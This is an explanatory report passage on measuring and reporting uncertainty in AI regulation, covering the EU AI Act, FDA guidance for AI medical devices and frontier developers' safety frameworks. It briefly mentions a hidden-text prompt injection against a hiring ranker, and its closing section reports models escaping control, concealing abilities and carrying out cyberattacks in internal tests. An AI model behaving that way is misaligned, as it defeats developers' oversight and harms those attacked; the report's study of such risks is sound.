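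The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "acceptable" in the company's judgment. The Act doesn't define the word. *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) compares Article 9 with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Under that standard, a manufacturer writes down its criteria for acceptable risk in advance. If a risk fails those criteria and can't practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may weigh it against the benefit to patients. Article 9 doesn't include this step.

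The Act also does not address uncertainty in the risk estimate. Suppose the company's best estimate is that the career-gap problem causes 40 in every 10,000 applicants to lose a place on a shortlist, but the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 150. If the company has decided to accept at most 100, the risk is acceptable on the best estimate but unacceptable at the upper end, and the Act lets the company choose which number to use.

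Article 9 requires the company to test the ranker before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. This stops a provider from choosing its pass mark after seeing the results, but the Act doesn't explain what makes a threshold probabilistic. Like the bank with its 4% limit on loan defaults, the company could compare either the measured error rate or the upper end of the interval with its threshold.

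### Data, documentation and logs

Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data also need "appropriate statistical properties" for the people on whom employers will use the system. The company in Lyon has 200,000 old applications, most of them for office jobs in France. If it wants to sell the ranker to Polish warehouses, it must identify and address the gap in its data.

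The old records show whom recruiters invited to an interview, not who would have done the job well. So a ranker that reproduced the recruiters' prejudices could score very well on a test that used their decisions as the right answers.

To find out whether the ranker treats disabled applicants worse, the company has to know who is disabled, and EU law restricts the use of such data. Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added to replace a similar provision in Article 10, lets providers process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, isn't adequate. They have to delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Even with permission, a company that can identify only 40 disabled applicants will probably detect only very large differences in accuracy.

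The statistical detail belongs in the technical documentation. Annex IV calls for the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics and an explanation of why they are appropriate, the overall expected accuracy, the accuracy for specific groups, and dated and signed test reports. An official with the test reports could calculate a confidence interval even if the company hadn't. But the company prepares this documentation for the authorities and doesn't have to give it to employers.

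Article 12 requires the ranker to record events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. The company must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months may be too short here, because an employer might need a year to judge a new employee's performance, and by then the record of the original score could be gone.

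### Which figures the provider has to declare

An employer mostly has to rely on the instructions for use. Article 15 requires these instructions to include "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Article 13 adds the levels of robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires the provider to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect these levels.

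| Information | Does the employer have to receive it? |
|---|---|
| Level of accuracy, with the metrics | Yes |
| Level of robustness | Yes, but the Act doesn't specify a metric |
| Performance for specific groups | "When appropriate" |
| Information about the test data | "When appropriate"; the number of cases isn't mentioned |
| Confidence interval | No |
| Calibration | No |
| Uncertainty of each output | Not by name |

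Article 13 refers to the accuracy that the provider has tested and that "can be expected". The declared figure is therefore partly a prediction of the ranker's accuracy on applications it hasn't seen, which Keller and colleagues call generalised accuracy. Predictions are uncertain, so it would have been natural to require an interval around the figure.

The robustness figure is even less defined. Article 15 uses "robustness" mainly to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to connect these legal terms with those used in machine learning research, to help inform the standards and measurement methods that Article 15 leaves to others.

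The company could test the ranker by submitting 1,000 applications twice, once as PDF files and once as plain text, and counting how many applicants move on or off the shortlist. It could repeat the test with spelling mistakes or a different order of sections. Each test would give a different number, and the company could declare whichever looked best. Hidden white text with an instruction to rank an applicant first is an attack, so the company would test for that separately.

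Article 15 also covers systems that continue to learn after release. If the ranker learns from employers' hiring decisions, it mostly learns about people it has already ranked highly, so its early mistakes can influence its later scores. The provider has to eliminate the risk of such feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible.

### Two declarations of 90% accuracy

Suppose the instructions for use of two competing systems that rank job applicants both state: "Accuracy: 90%, measured as agreement with a panel of experienced recruiters on whether an applicant belongs on the shortlist." Ranker A was tested by its provider on 100 applications, and ranker B by its provider on 10,000. In each test, a tenth of the applications came from people over 55, and both rankers were also 90% accurate on those.

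| | Ranker A | Ranker B |
|---|---|---|
| Declared accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Right answers | 90 of 100 | 9,000 of 10,000 |
| 95% Wilson interval | 82.6% to 94.5% | 89.4% to 90.6% |
| Wrong decisions per 20,000 applications | 1,100 to 3,500 | 1,900 to 2,100 |
| Applicants over 55, right answers | 9 of 10 | 900 of 1,000 |
| 95% Wilson interval for this group | 60% to 98% | 88% to 92% |

An employer who wants at least 85% accuracy has good evidence that ranker B meets this requirement, but not that ranker A does. Ranker A's test provides almost no evidence about its accuracy for applicants over 55. Yet the employer sees the same sentence in both declarations, and both appear to include the accuracy level and metric that Article 15 requires.

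The accuracy figure alone also doesn't show which kinds of mistake a system makes. If only one applicant in ten belongs on the shortlist, a program that rejected everybody would be 90% accurate. An employer needs to know how many suitable people a ranker misses and how many unsuitable ones it lets through. For similar reasons, *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) recommends reporting several complementary metrics.

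The employer also needs to know where the test cases came from. If all 10,000 of ranker B's test applications came from one supermarket chain, a law firm might do better with ranker A.

### Uncertainty about a single applicant

The employer interviews the top 20 applicants, so the 20th gets an interview and the 21st does not. Suppose the 20th scores 71.3 and the 21st scores 71.1. If the errors in the scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, there is about a 49% chance that the lower-ranked applicant is actually better, but the ranked list doesn't show this uncertainty.

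The Act doesn't explicitly require the company to show this, but some provisions could support such a requirement. Article 13 requires the instructions to include, where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output. Article 14 requires the people overseeing a system to be able to interpret its output correctly and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A recruiter who doesn't know that two scores are practically tied can hardly interpret them correctly. A court or regulator might accept that argument, but a provider can't know in advance.

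Because accuracy describes only average performance, Schnurr recommends that regulators recognise uncertainty estimates for individual outputs as an effective safeguard. The ranker could mark applicants within five points of the cut-off as "too close to call" and leave the choice to a recruiter. The company would first have to check that the estimates were calibrated.

### Monitoring and serious incidents

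Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on the released ranker's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still complies. The Act doesn't specify how often to do this, or how large a drop in accuracy should trigger action. Under the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission, the EU's executive, will publish guidance with a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, instead of the compulsory template it was going to issue. Providers of Annex III systems will then have three months before the rules apply.

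The company depends on employers for much of the data because they know whom they interviewed and hired. Schnurr recommends arrangements for employers to report problems and for the provider to update the instructions for use in response. The provider could also use this feedback to correct an accuracy figure that turned out to be too optimistic. But employers, like banks that refuse loans, rarely learn anything about the people they rejected, unless they interview a few low-ranked applicants chosen at random.

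A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination, which is the part of the definition most relevant to the ranker. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with the AI system or a "reasonable likelihood" of one, and generally within 15 days of learning of the incident.

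Suppose the monitoring data show that the ranker shortlisted 150 of 500 men and 120 of 500 women. The difference is six percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 11.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A statistical test can give the company a reason to investigate, but it can't settle whether the company has an incident to report, because whether the ranker broke the law depends on the applicants' qualifications and on the factors the ranker used.

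### How standards are meant to define "appropriate"

The European Commission's *Recital 74* page ties appropriate accuracy to a system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". That isn't something a tester can check. The Act relies on harmonised standards to fill the gap, which works like this:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for particular requirements.
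2. Their joint AI committee drafts them and sends them out for comment and a vote.
3. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. A provider that follows the standard then benefits from a presumption that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

A useful accuracy standard for rankers might require at least 1,000 test applications from the sectors where employers will use the product, and an error rate whose upper confidence limit is below a stated figure. Testers could check both requirements. The Commission seemed to have a similar standard in mind in its original 2023 request, which, according to Schnurr, called for tools and metrics to measure accuracy against "suitably defined levels". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2025) replaced that request with a new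 one in June 2025.

So far, the standards are mostly about procedures:

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published by July 2026, in the Official Journal since October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for comment, dated May 2026 |
| prEN 18229, Part 1 | Logging | Draft sent out for comment, dated May 2026 |
| prEN 18229, Parts 2 and 3 | Transparency, human oversight | In development in July 2026 |

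**Quality management.** CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as the first standard in support of the Act. The standard covers how providers in any sector set up and maintain their quality management systems. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. A provider can have an excellent testing procedure and still sell an inaccurate product, so following EN 18286 is little evidence that the ranker's 90% is good enough.

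CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has separate procedures for individual risks and for the overall residual risk, and an annex on the evidence behind the criteria. Under the draft, the company in Lyon would have to justify its limit of 100 wrongly excluded applicants per 10,000, which is better than leaving the judgement unexplained. The draft mentions statistics briefly in its definitions, in a note that a test report "may contain statistical analysis".

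**Trustworthiness.** The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers logging. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list of major projects from Luxembourg's government, lists transparency and human oversight as the framework's other two parts. The list has no general standard on accuracy and robustness, though one could exist outside the major projects. It includes a European draft on accuracy in computer vision, as well as international projects on language processing and on classification and recommendation, which are closer to the ranker's task. ISO/IEC TS 25223, the planned specification on uncertainty, could eventually supply methods.

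To speed up the development of standards, CEN and CENELEC allow a delayed standard to skip its final vote if the earlier round of comments and voting goes well (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could damage consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Reviewers might point out a technical flaw such as a missing confidence interval, and the first version could still go into use without the correction.

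### Thresholds in law or sector by sector

If the standards don't define appropriate accuracy, each company will decide for itself, and different national authorities may disagree. One remedy is to give numerical thresholds legal force. Schnurr cites a proposal by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, from a debate about AI liability, for standards that work as safe harbours. A provider could presume that its system complied if it met the stated threshold. A second threshold could set the level below which authorities would presume that it didn't. The numbers would be in the standards rather than in the Act, so experts could revise them without new legislation.

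If regulators set the pass mark, companies would know what to aim for, buyers could compare products, and providers couldn't lower the mark for themselves. The Basel Committee's limits for trading models show that regulators can write such a rule and specify how much bad luck to allow for.

Schnurr objects that a single accuracy threshold can rarely suit all high-risk systems, because accuracy means different things in different uses. In a connected car, for example, response time may matter as much as the answer. A threshold that is too strict could keep useful systems off the market, and one that is too lenient would give dangerous systems legal protection. He therefore favours separate standards for each field, such as recruitment or credit. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, similarly treats the suitability of an accuracy threshold as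 something to assess in context rather than with a yes-or-no check.

Schnurr does propose one general rule, that a high-risk system should be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task, or as a better non-AI system if one is in common use. Other AI systems would raise this minimum only once their accuracy was well established, so that one exceptional product didn't make all its competitors illegal. A provider could fall below the minimum if it proved that the benefits to society outweighed the risks. The rule is stricter than anything in the Act's text, even though Schnurr wrote the paper for a think tank and the project had support or input from companies including Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in workable limits.

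The comparison with human accuracy also needs a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the company's ranker gets 84% of 400 applications right, and recruiters get 81% of another 400 right. The ranker seems three points better, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +8 points, so the recruiters could be more accurate. If the right answer is whatever a panel of recruiters decides, the human score mostly measures how often recruiters agree with one another. Schnurr accepts that the comparison doesn't work where nobody knows the true answer, and he would have authorities judge such cases individually.

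Those who want thresholds set sector by sector have the stronger argument. A pass mark for ranking applicants would be meaningless for an exam-marking system, and the Basel limits cover only one narrow kind of model. But as with NIST's framework, this doesn't justify omitting rules for how tests are reported. A general standard could require every provider to report the number and source of its test cases, and an uncertainty interval, alongside the declared accuracy.

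## US medical device regulation across the product lifecycle

Before a company can sell an AI-enabled medical device in the United States, it usually has to submit evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) suggests comparing the worse end of a measured figure's confidence interval with the goal, and warns that relying on the measured figure alone "is not generally acceptable in the primary analysis". NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act don't settle which of the two has to meet a goal.

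The FDA issued the draft on 7 January 2025 and hasn't finalised it. Its web page still marked the guidance as a draft in July 2026. The final version was on the lower-priority B-list in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finishing it had become one of the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. The final version won't be binding, so a company can use another approach that satisfies the law.

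The FDA takes a "total product lifecycle" approach, considering a device from design to withdrawal. The device's manufacturer describes how it built and tested the device and how it plans to keep it safe. There are three main routes to market. In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A De Novo request is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval (PMA) is for the riskiest devices.

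| Part of the submission | Stage | What the company should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | All | Hazards in normal use and during faults, including users misunderstanding the output |
| Data management | Data collection | Sources, sites, patient characteristics, limitations, and how the right answers were established |
| Model description | Building | Design, training, alert thresholds and any calibration, in enough detail for an expert to build an equivalent |
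| Validation | Testing | Goals set in advance, results with intervals, results by subgroup |
| Labelling | Deployment | Performance with intervals, known limitations, meaning of the output |
| Performance monitoring | Operation | How the company would detect a change and respond |

The FDA asks for much more about uncertainty in test results than about uncertainty in risk estimates. The risk assessment follows ISO 14971, the medical device standard, and the company has to reduce any unacceptable risk. But in the draft, the FDA doesn't ask for a range around the estimated probability of a harm.

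The FDA asks companies to describe the uncertainty in the reference standard, the method that supplies the right answers. Most test reports omit this. If three cardiologists label the test scans and often disagree, the company should report how much they disagree. The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and the FDA suggests at least three US sites in different regions. It also warns that foreign data may not represent American patients. Eniolade's kidney-disease models, trained in India and tested in Boston, illustrate this problem.

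### A required sensitivity of 85%

Suppose a company is developing software to detect a heart condition and sets a goal of 85% sensitivity. These are four possible results:

| Patients with the condition | Found | Measured sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval | Meets the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 83% to 94% | Not shown |
| 200 | 180 | 90% | 85.1% to 93% | Just |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 88% to 92% | Yes |
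| 1,000 | 870 | 87% | 84.8% to 89% | Not shown |

All four measured figures are above 85%, but only two of the tests show that the device meets the goal.

This rule limits the chance of accepting a device that isn't good enough. If the true sensitivity is exactly 85%, the lower end of the interval will be above 85% only about 2.5% of the time. If only the measured sensitivity had to be above 85%, the same device would pass about half the time.

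The company's risk is that a good device fails. With 200 patients who have the condition, a device with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass about 56% of the time. Raising the chance of passing to 90% takes about 470 such patients. That means enrolling about 2,350 participants if 20% of them have the condition, or about 23,500 if 2% do. The FDA asks companies to justify their sample size but doesn't specify how likely a good device should be to pass.

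The company, not the FDA, proposes the 85% goal before the study and gives clinical reasons for it, such as results from earlier research. This is similar to the AI Act's "prior defined metrics", but FDA reviewers can reject a company's goal as too low, while the seller of an AI system that ranks job applicants in the EU checks its own compliance.

#### Images the software refuses to read

A company can also improve its software's measured sensitivity by having the software reject difficult cases. The FDA describes two hypothetical phone apps that use the same diagnostic model to detect a skin disease. App A rejects more photos as "low quality" than app B, and may seem more accurate because it skipped the hard cases.

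With invented figures for 1,000 patients who have the disease, the difference could look like this:

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Photos rejected | 200 | 20 |
| Cases found among the rest | 740 of 800 | 860 of 980 |
| Sensitivity without rejected photos | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Sensitivity if rejected photos count as missed | 74% | 86% |

The FDA recommends reporting the proportion of rejected photos and repeating the analysis as if the model had got them all wrong. Counting them all as errors may be too harsh if patients can take another photo. But it would reveal the kind of problem researchers found with the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, where leaving out patients without a usable score made sensitivity look higher.

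#### Doctors and devices together

When a doctor makes the final decision, the doctor's accuracy with the device may be a more useful figure than the device's own sensitivity. For software that helps doctors interpret medical images, companies typically measure this with a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same cases with and without the software. The result is uncertain because the study includes only a sample of patients and doctors. Adding 1,000 scans to a study with eight radiologists won't show how well a ninth would work with the software.

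### The FDA's invented heart device

To show what a public summary could look like, the FDA made up a device that screens for "Disease X" using a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The company tests it on 25,000 patients from five US health systems, 5,000 of whom have the disease. It has two goals, and the lower end of the 95% interval has to meet both:

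| Measure | Goal for the lower end | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 84% | 82.9% to 85.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 55.3% | 54.1% to 56.4% |

The device passes comfortably. But its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are right, depends heavily on how common the disease is. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) and prevalence $p$,

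$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

The device's specificity is 83%, and 20% of the patients in the study have the disease. In a clinic where 5% of the people tested have the disease, only about 21% of positive results would be correct. That share falls below 50% once prevalence drops below about 17%. The narrow interval around the study's figure of 55.3% does not reflect this effect, because it only describes patients like those in the study.

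Prevalence is likely to be lower in practice. The study included only patients who had an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, within 30 days after the ECG, and doctors usually order that scan because they suspect a problem. The FDA describes the device as useful where heart imaging may not be available, so many of its patients could be healthier than those in the study.

#### Subgroups with few patients

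The FDA recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment, with an interval around each result. In the example, the intervals show that the true sensitivity could be below the 75% goal in two small groups. American Indian and Alaska Native patients make up 1.3% of the sample, or about 325 people. If a fifth of them have the disease, the measured sensitivity of 81.6% is based on about 65 patients and has an interval from roughly 70% to 89%. For Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, the interval is based on about 15 people with the disease and runs from 59% to 95%.

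The FDA expects a study to include "reasonable numbers" of patients from each subgroup, but not enough to prove good performance in a subgroup unless the company makes a specific claim about it. This is a sensible compromise, since testing every small group as thoroughly as the whole population could make a study unaffordable. Still, the 83.6% measured for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients gives a doctor almost no evidence of how the device performs in that group.

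#### A weak comparison with the older device

Because the example is a 510(k) submission, it also compares the device with an older one, which has a sensitivity of 82%, with an interval from 78% to 85%. The comparison table lists the new device's sensitivity as 87% and includes the conclusion that it performs better. But the 87% comes from data used during development. In the independent test, the new device's sensitivity was 84%, with an interval that overlaps the older device's. That is a difference of two percentage points, give or take about four if the two results are independent.

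The example is invented and isn't policy, and equivalence doesn't require the new device to be better, but companies may still copy the format. The final guidance would be better if it used the test result in the comparison and put an interval around the difference.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

A device can give different answers for the same patient because its measurements vary. Repeatability is how closely results agree when someone repeats a measurement under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when conditions change in a planned way, such as with a different operator or machine. The FDA recommends measuring both where feasible and appropriate.

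A skin app might refer people to a doctor when their score is above 0.60. Suppose one patient's photos average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between photos taken on the same phone. If the scores are normally distributed, about 2% of photos would put this patient below the threshold.

Different phones add variation of their own, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.10. If the two sources are independent, their variances add up, so the total standard deviation is

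$$\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 0.11$$

Now about 19% of photos would put the patient below the threshold. A repeatability study on a single phone would miss most of this problem.

Such a study is relatively cheap because it doesn't need to establish who has the disease. For the same reason, it can't show that the app's scores are accurate, since an app that gave everyone a score of 0.70 would be perfectly repeatable. Some devices can't be studied this way. Repeating an X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation, and a monitor that tracks changing blood pressure never measures exactly the same thing twice.

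### What users learn about a single result

The FDA recommends that labels include confidence intervals for all performance estimates and explain what the output means. For the public summary, it recommends describing "the statistical confidence level of predictions" and other measures of uncertainty, "as applicable". This wording could mean a probability for each patient, but the FDA doesn't clearly require one.

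Its own Disease X device can give only three messages: the disease is present and needs further evaluation, the disease is unlikely, or the recording isn't good enough. A patient barely above the threshold gets the same message as one far above it. The doctor therefore sees almost nothing about output uncertainty, although the summary describes test-result uncertainty in some detail.

The summary does include a useful plain-language explanation. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease, the device would find 168 of them and wrongly flag 136 healthy people. A doctor can work out that a positive result is correct slightly more than half the time. The message "Presence of Disease X" sounds much more certain than that.

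The FDA warns that adding visual explanations, such as a heatmap of the areas that influenced a result, can mislead users if the company hasn't tested the explanations with them. The same caution should apply to percentages. If the software shows a 90% chance of disease, the company should first check that its probabilities are calibrated and then check that doctors understand them.

### Monitoring after authorisation

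A device's performance can deteriorate after it goes on sale, and users may not notice. The FDA says manufacturers should generally have a monitoring plan, but it usually doesn't require one in a 510(k) submission. It can, however, make a plan a condition of premarket approval or require one for a new type of device under De Novo. In every case, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

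A good plan would cover changes in patients, input data and users' behaviour, and explain how the company will correct problems and inform users. But the FDA doesn't specify how large a drop in performance should trigger action. In the Disease X example, each hospital tries the device for a month before using it widely. Software then calculates the device's performance every six months and sends an email if the result is outside "the expected range", which the example doesn't define.

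Suppose a hospital sees 100 patients with the disease every six months. If the device's true sensitivity is 84%, about 95% of six-monthly results would fall between 77% and 91%, which could serve as the expected range. If sensitivity fell to 75%, a single check would miss the change more than a third of the time. The one-month trial would include about 17 patients with the disease. If the device found 14 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 59% to 94%. The trial could reveal a broken data connection but would be unlikely to reveal a ten-point drop in sensitivity.

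As with sepsis alerts, the hospital also has to check some patients with negative results to find the cases the device missed. These checks require extra echocardiograms, which cost money and use up appointments. Drift detectors are cheaper, but they only detect changes in the inputs.

### Changes approved in advance

Normally, a significant change to a device can require a new submission. For software that a company wants to retrain regularly, this could mean slow and expensive updates. A predetermined change control plan avoids the problem by having the FDA review future changes in advance. In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance from August 2025, the agency recommends that a plan contain three parts:

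1. **The planned changes.** The maker of an ECG device might want to retrain it every year and make it work with a fifth brand of ECG machine.
2. **The method.** The company describes how it will develop, test and release each change.
3. **The impact assessment.** It considers how the changes could affect patients.

Once the FDA has authorised the device and its plan, the company can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one, but it couldn't use this plan to start screening children, for example. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance explains when a change still needs a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding.

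The acceptance criteria matter a great deal because the company will apply them itself. Yoo and Bailey report in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* that an early version of the FDA's concept called for metrics, statistical analysis plans and performance targets for the revised algorithm. A target such as "sensitivity of at least 85%" is incomplete unless the plan also specifies the number of test cases and whether the lower end of the confidence interval must reach 85%.

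#### Comparing an update with the current version

A company may also want to show that an update isn't much worse than the current version. Suppose its plan allows a loss of at most two percentage points, and the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference has to stay within that limit. Of the same 1,000 cases, the current version finds 900 and the update finds 895. The current version finds 30 cases that the update misses, and the update finds 25 that the current version misses.

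The difference is −0.5 points, with an interval from about −1.95 to +0.95, so the update just passes. If the company had tested the two versions on separate groups of 1,000 patients and got the same totals, the interval would have run from about −3.2 to +2.2, and the update would have failed. Testing on the same patients removes the variation caused by one group being harder to diagnose than the other. The FDA recommends this kind of comparison in its draft lifecycle guidance.

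Comparing each update only with the previous one can miss a large cumulative loss in performance. Five updates could each lose two percentage points of true sensitivity, taking a device from 90% to 80%. A safer plan would compare every update with the version the FDA originally authorised and also require the lower end of the interval for the updated device's sensitivity to be above 85%.

Testing many updates also raises the chance that one passes by luck. If a company tests ten retrained versions on separate sets of patients, and all ten have a true sensitivity of exactly 85%, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will pass. Reusing one test set doesn't solve this, because developers can gradually adapt their models to it. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks companies to keep test data away from developers and to decide in advance how to account for multiple tests. A change control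 plan could limit the number of attempts per year and require fresh test data for each release.

### Requests for public comment

The FDA has also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including those with generative AI, with responses due by 1 December 2025. Yoo and Bailey list six areas of interest, including which metrics companies use, where their data come from, when they have human experts review the results and what triggers a further assessment. The draft guidance largely leaves these practical questions to companies. Yoo and Bailey expected that the FDA might eventually require monitoring plans in submissions, but thought it unclear how the agency would weigh the risks against commercial concerns.

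A separate request followed on 18 August 2026, when the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency asked about risk assessment, evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the paper received more than 500 comments with competing advice.

One proposal in the paper is to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), and wants the FDA to refine it and use it to decide how much evidence a company needs. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, among others, so it has an interest in lighter requirements for simpler products.

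Neither factor measures how often a device is wrong, so the FDA would still need test results. It could use the factors to decide how strong those results must be. A modest test might be enough for software that drafts a leaflet for a nurse to check. If a system can order a drug by itself, the FDA could demand a much lower upper limit on the rate of dangerous errors. Demonstrating a very low rate can take tens of thousands of test cases, and someone would have to check the device's output in every one.

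## Risk reports by developers of the most capable AI models

Developers of the most capable AI models, or frontier models, have to judge the risk of some harms that have never happened, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic or escaping its developer's control. Unlike a medical device maker, which can count its device's mistakes, they have no past cases of these harms to count. They rely on indirect evidence about what a model can do, how it behaves in tests and how well its safeguards work, so most of the uncertainty is in the risk estimate.

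Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy on how evidence about a model's risks should affect its safeguards and release. Anthropic (2026) describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary, although California now requires large developers to publish one.

### From a capability threshold to a release decision

The frameworks use different terms but have four main parts:

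1. **Capability threshold.** The developer describes an ability that would make severe harm much more likely, such as giving a novice enough help to produce a known biological weapon.
2. **Evaluation.** It tests whether a model has that ability or is close to it.
3. **Safeguards.** If so, the developer adds protections, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security against theft of the model.
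4. **Decision.** Senior staff decide whether the residual risk is low enough to release the model. Some thresholds also apply to models that only the developer's own staff use.

The tests measure ability, and inferring risk from ability takes judgement. Ability is also hard to measure. In February 2026 METR, a nonprofit that studies the most capable AI agents, first estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of the software tasks that take a human expert about 14.5 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because the model had solved most of METR's tasks and few hard ones remained.

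By June, METR (2026) could no longer set an upper limit on ability with its quick tests. When it ran a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic to assess this more confidently.

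Developers could once rule out a danger with little effort, because a model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task probably can't do the hard version. Passing the easy version doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

Developers also need a safety margin because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it can complete 40-hour tasks, the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months, and new safeguards take six months to build. The company needs to start building them one and a half doublings early, when models can complete tasks of about 14 hours. If progress becomes twice as fast, it needs to start when models can complete five-hour tasks. If the company's estimate has an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, it could easily miss either point.

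### How three developers treat inconclusive evidence

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards without proof that a model had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind reported in August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, and it added safeguards while it continued testing.

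The table uses Anthropic's 2026 policy and the 2025 versions of the other two frameworks:

| | Safety margin | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research, which can apply on expectation alone | A company-wide risk report every three to six months |
| OpenAI | Test scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a threshold, followed by deeper investigation | When a new or updated release could plausibly cross a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover |
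| Google DeepMind | Alert thresholds meant to be reached before the dangerous level | Regular tests of the strongest models, with updates to the safety argument after release |

None of these policies gives a general rule for how wide the margin should be, or a maximum probability of catastrophe.

In a progress report, METR (2026) favours assessing a whole company periodically over checking each model once, at release. That fits how companies now use models internally. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff heavily used Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. A check tied to public release would come after months of such use, or not at all if the model were never released.

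Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't show that risks were under control. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle and says the change broke promises that many people had relied on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the flexibility as necessary, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Rigid rules can go wrong when nobody knows how to measure what they refer to. But a framework gives outsiders little assurance if the company can decide after an inconclusive test what the result should mean.

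### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's second company-wide risk report covers its models up to 15 July 2026. It rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend.) Between those ratings, Anthropic rated the risk from its model Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

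SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents, after three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could plausibly still support a rating of "very low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims, most of them worded as rough probabilities. One is that the models are "unlikely" to be concealing strong abilities. Another is that Anthropic is "very unlikely" to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally. Four lines of evidence support the second claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

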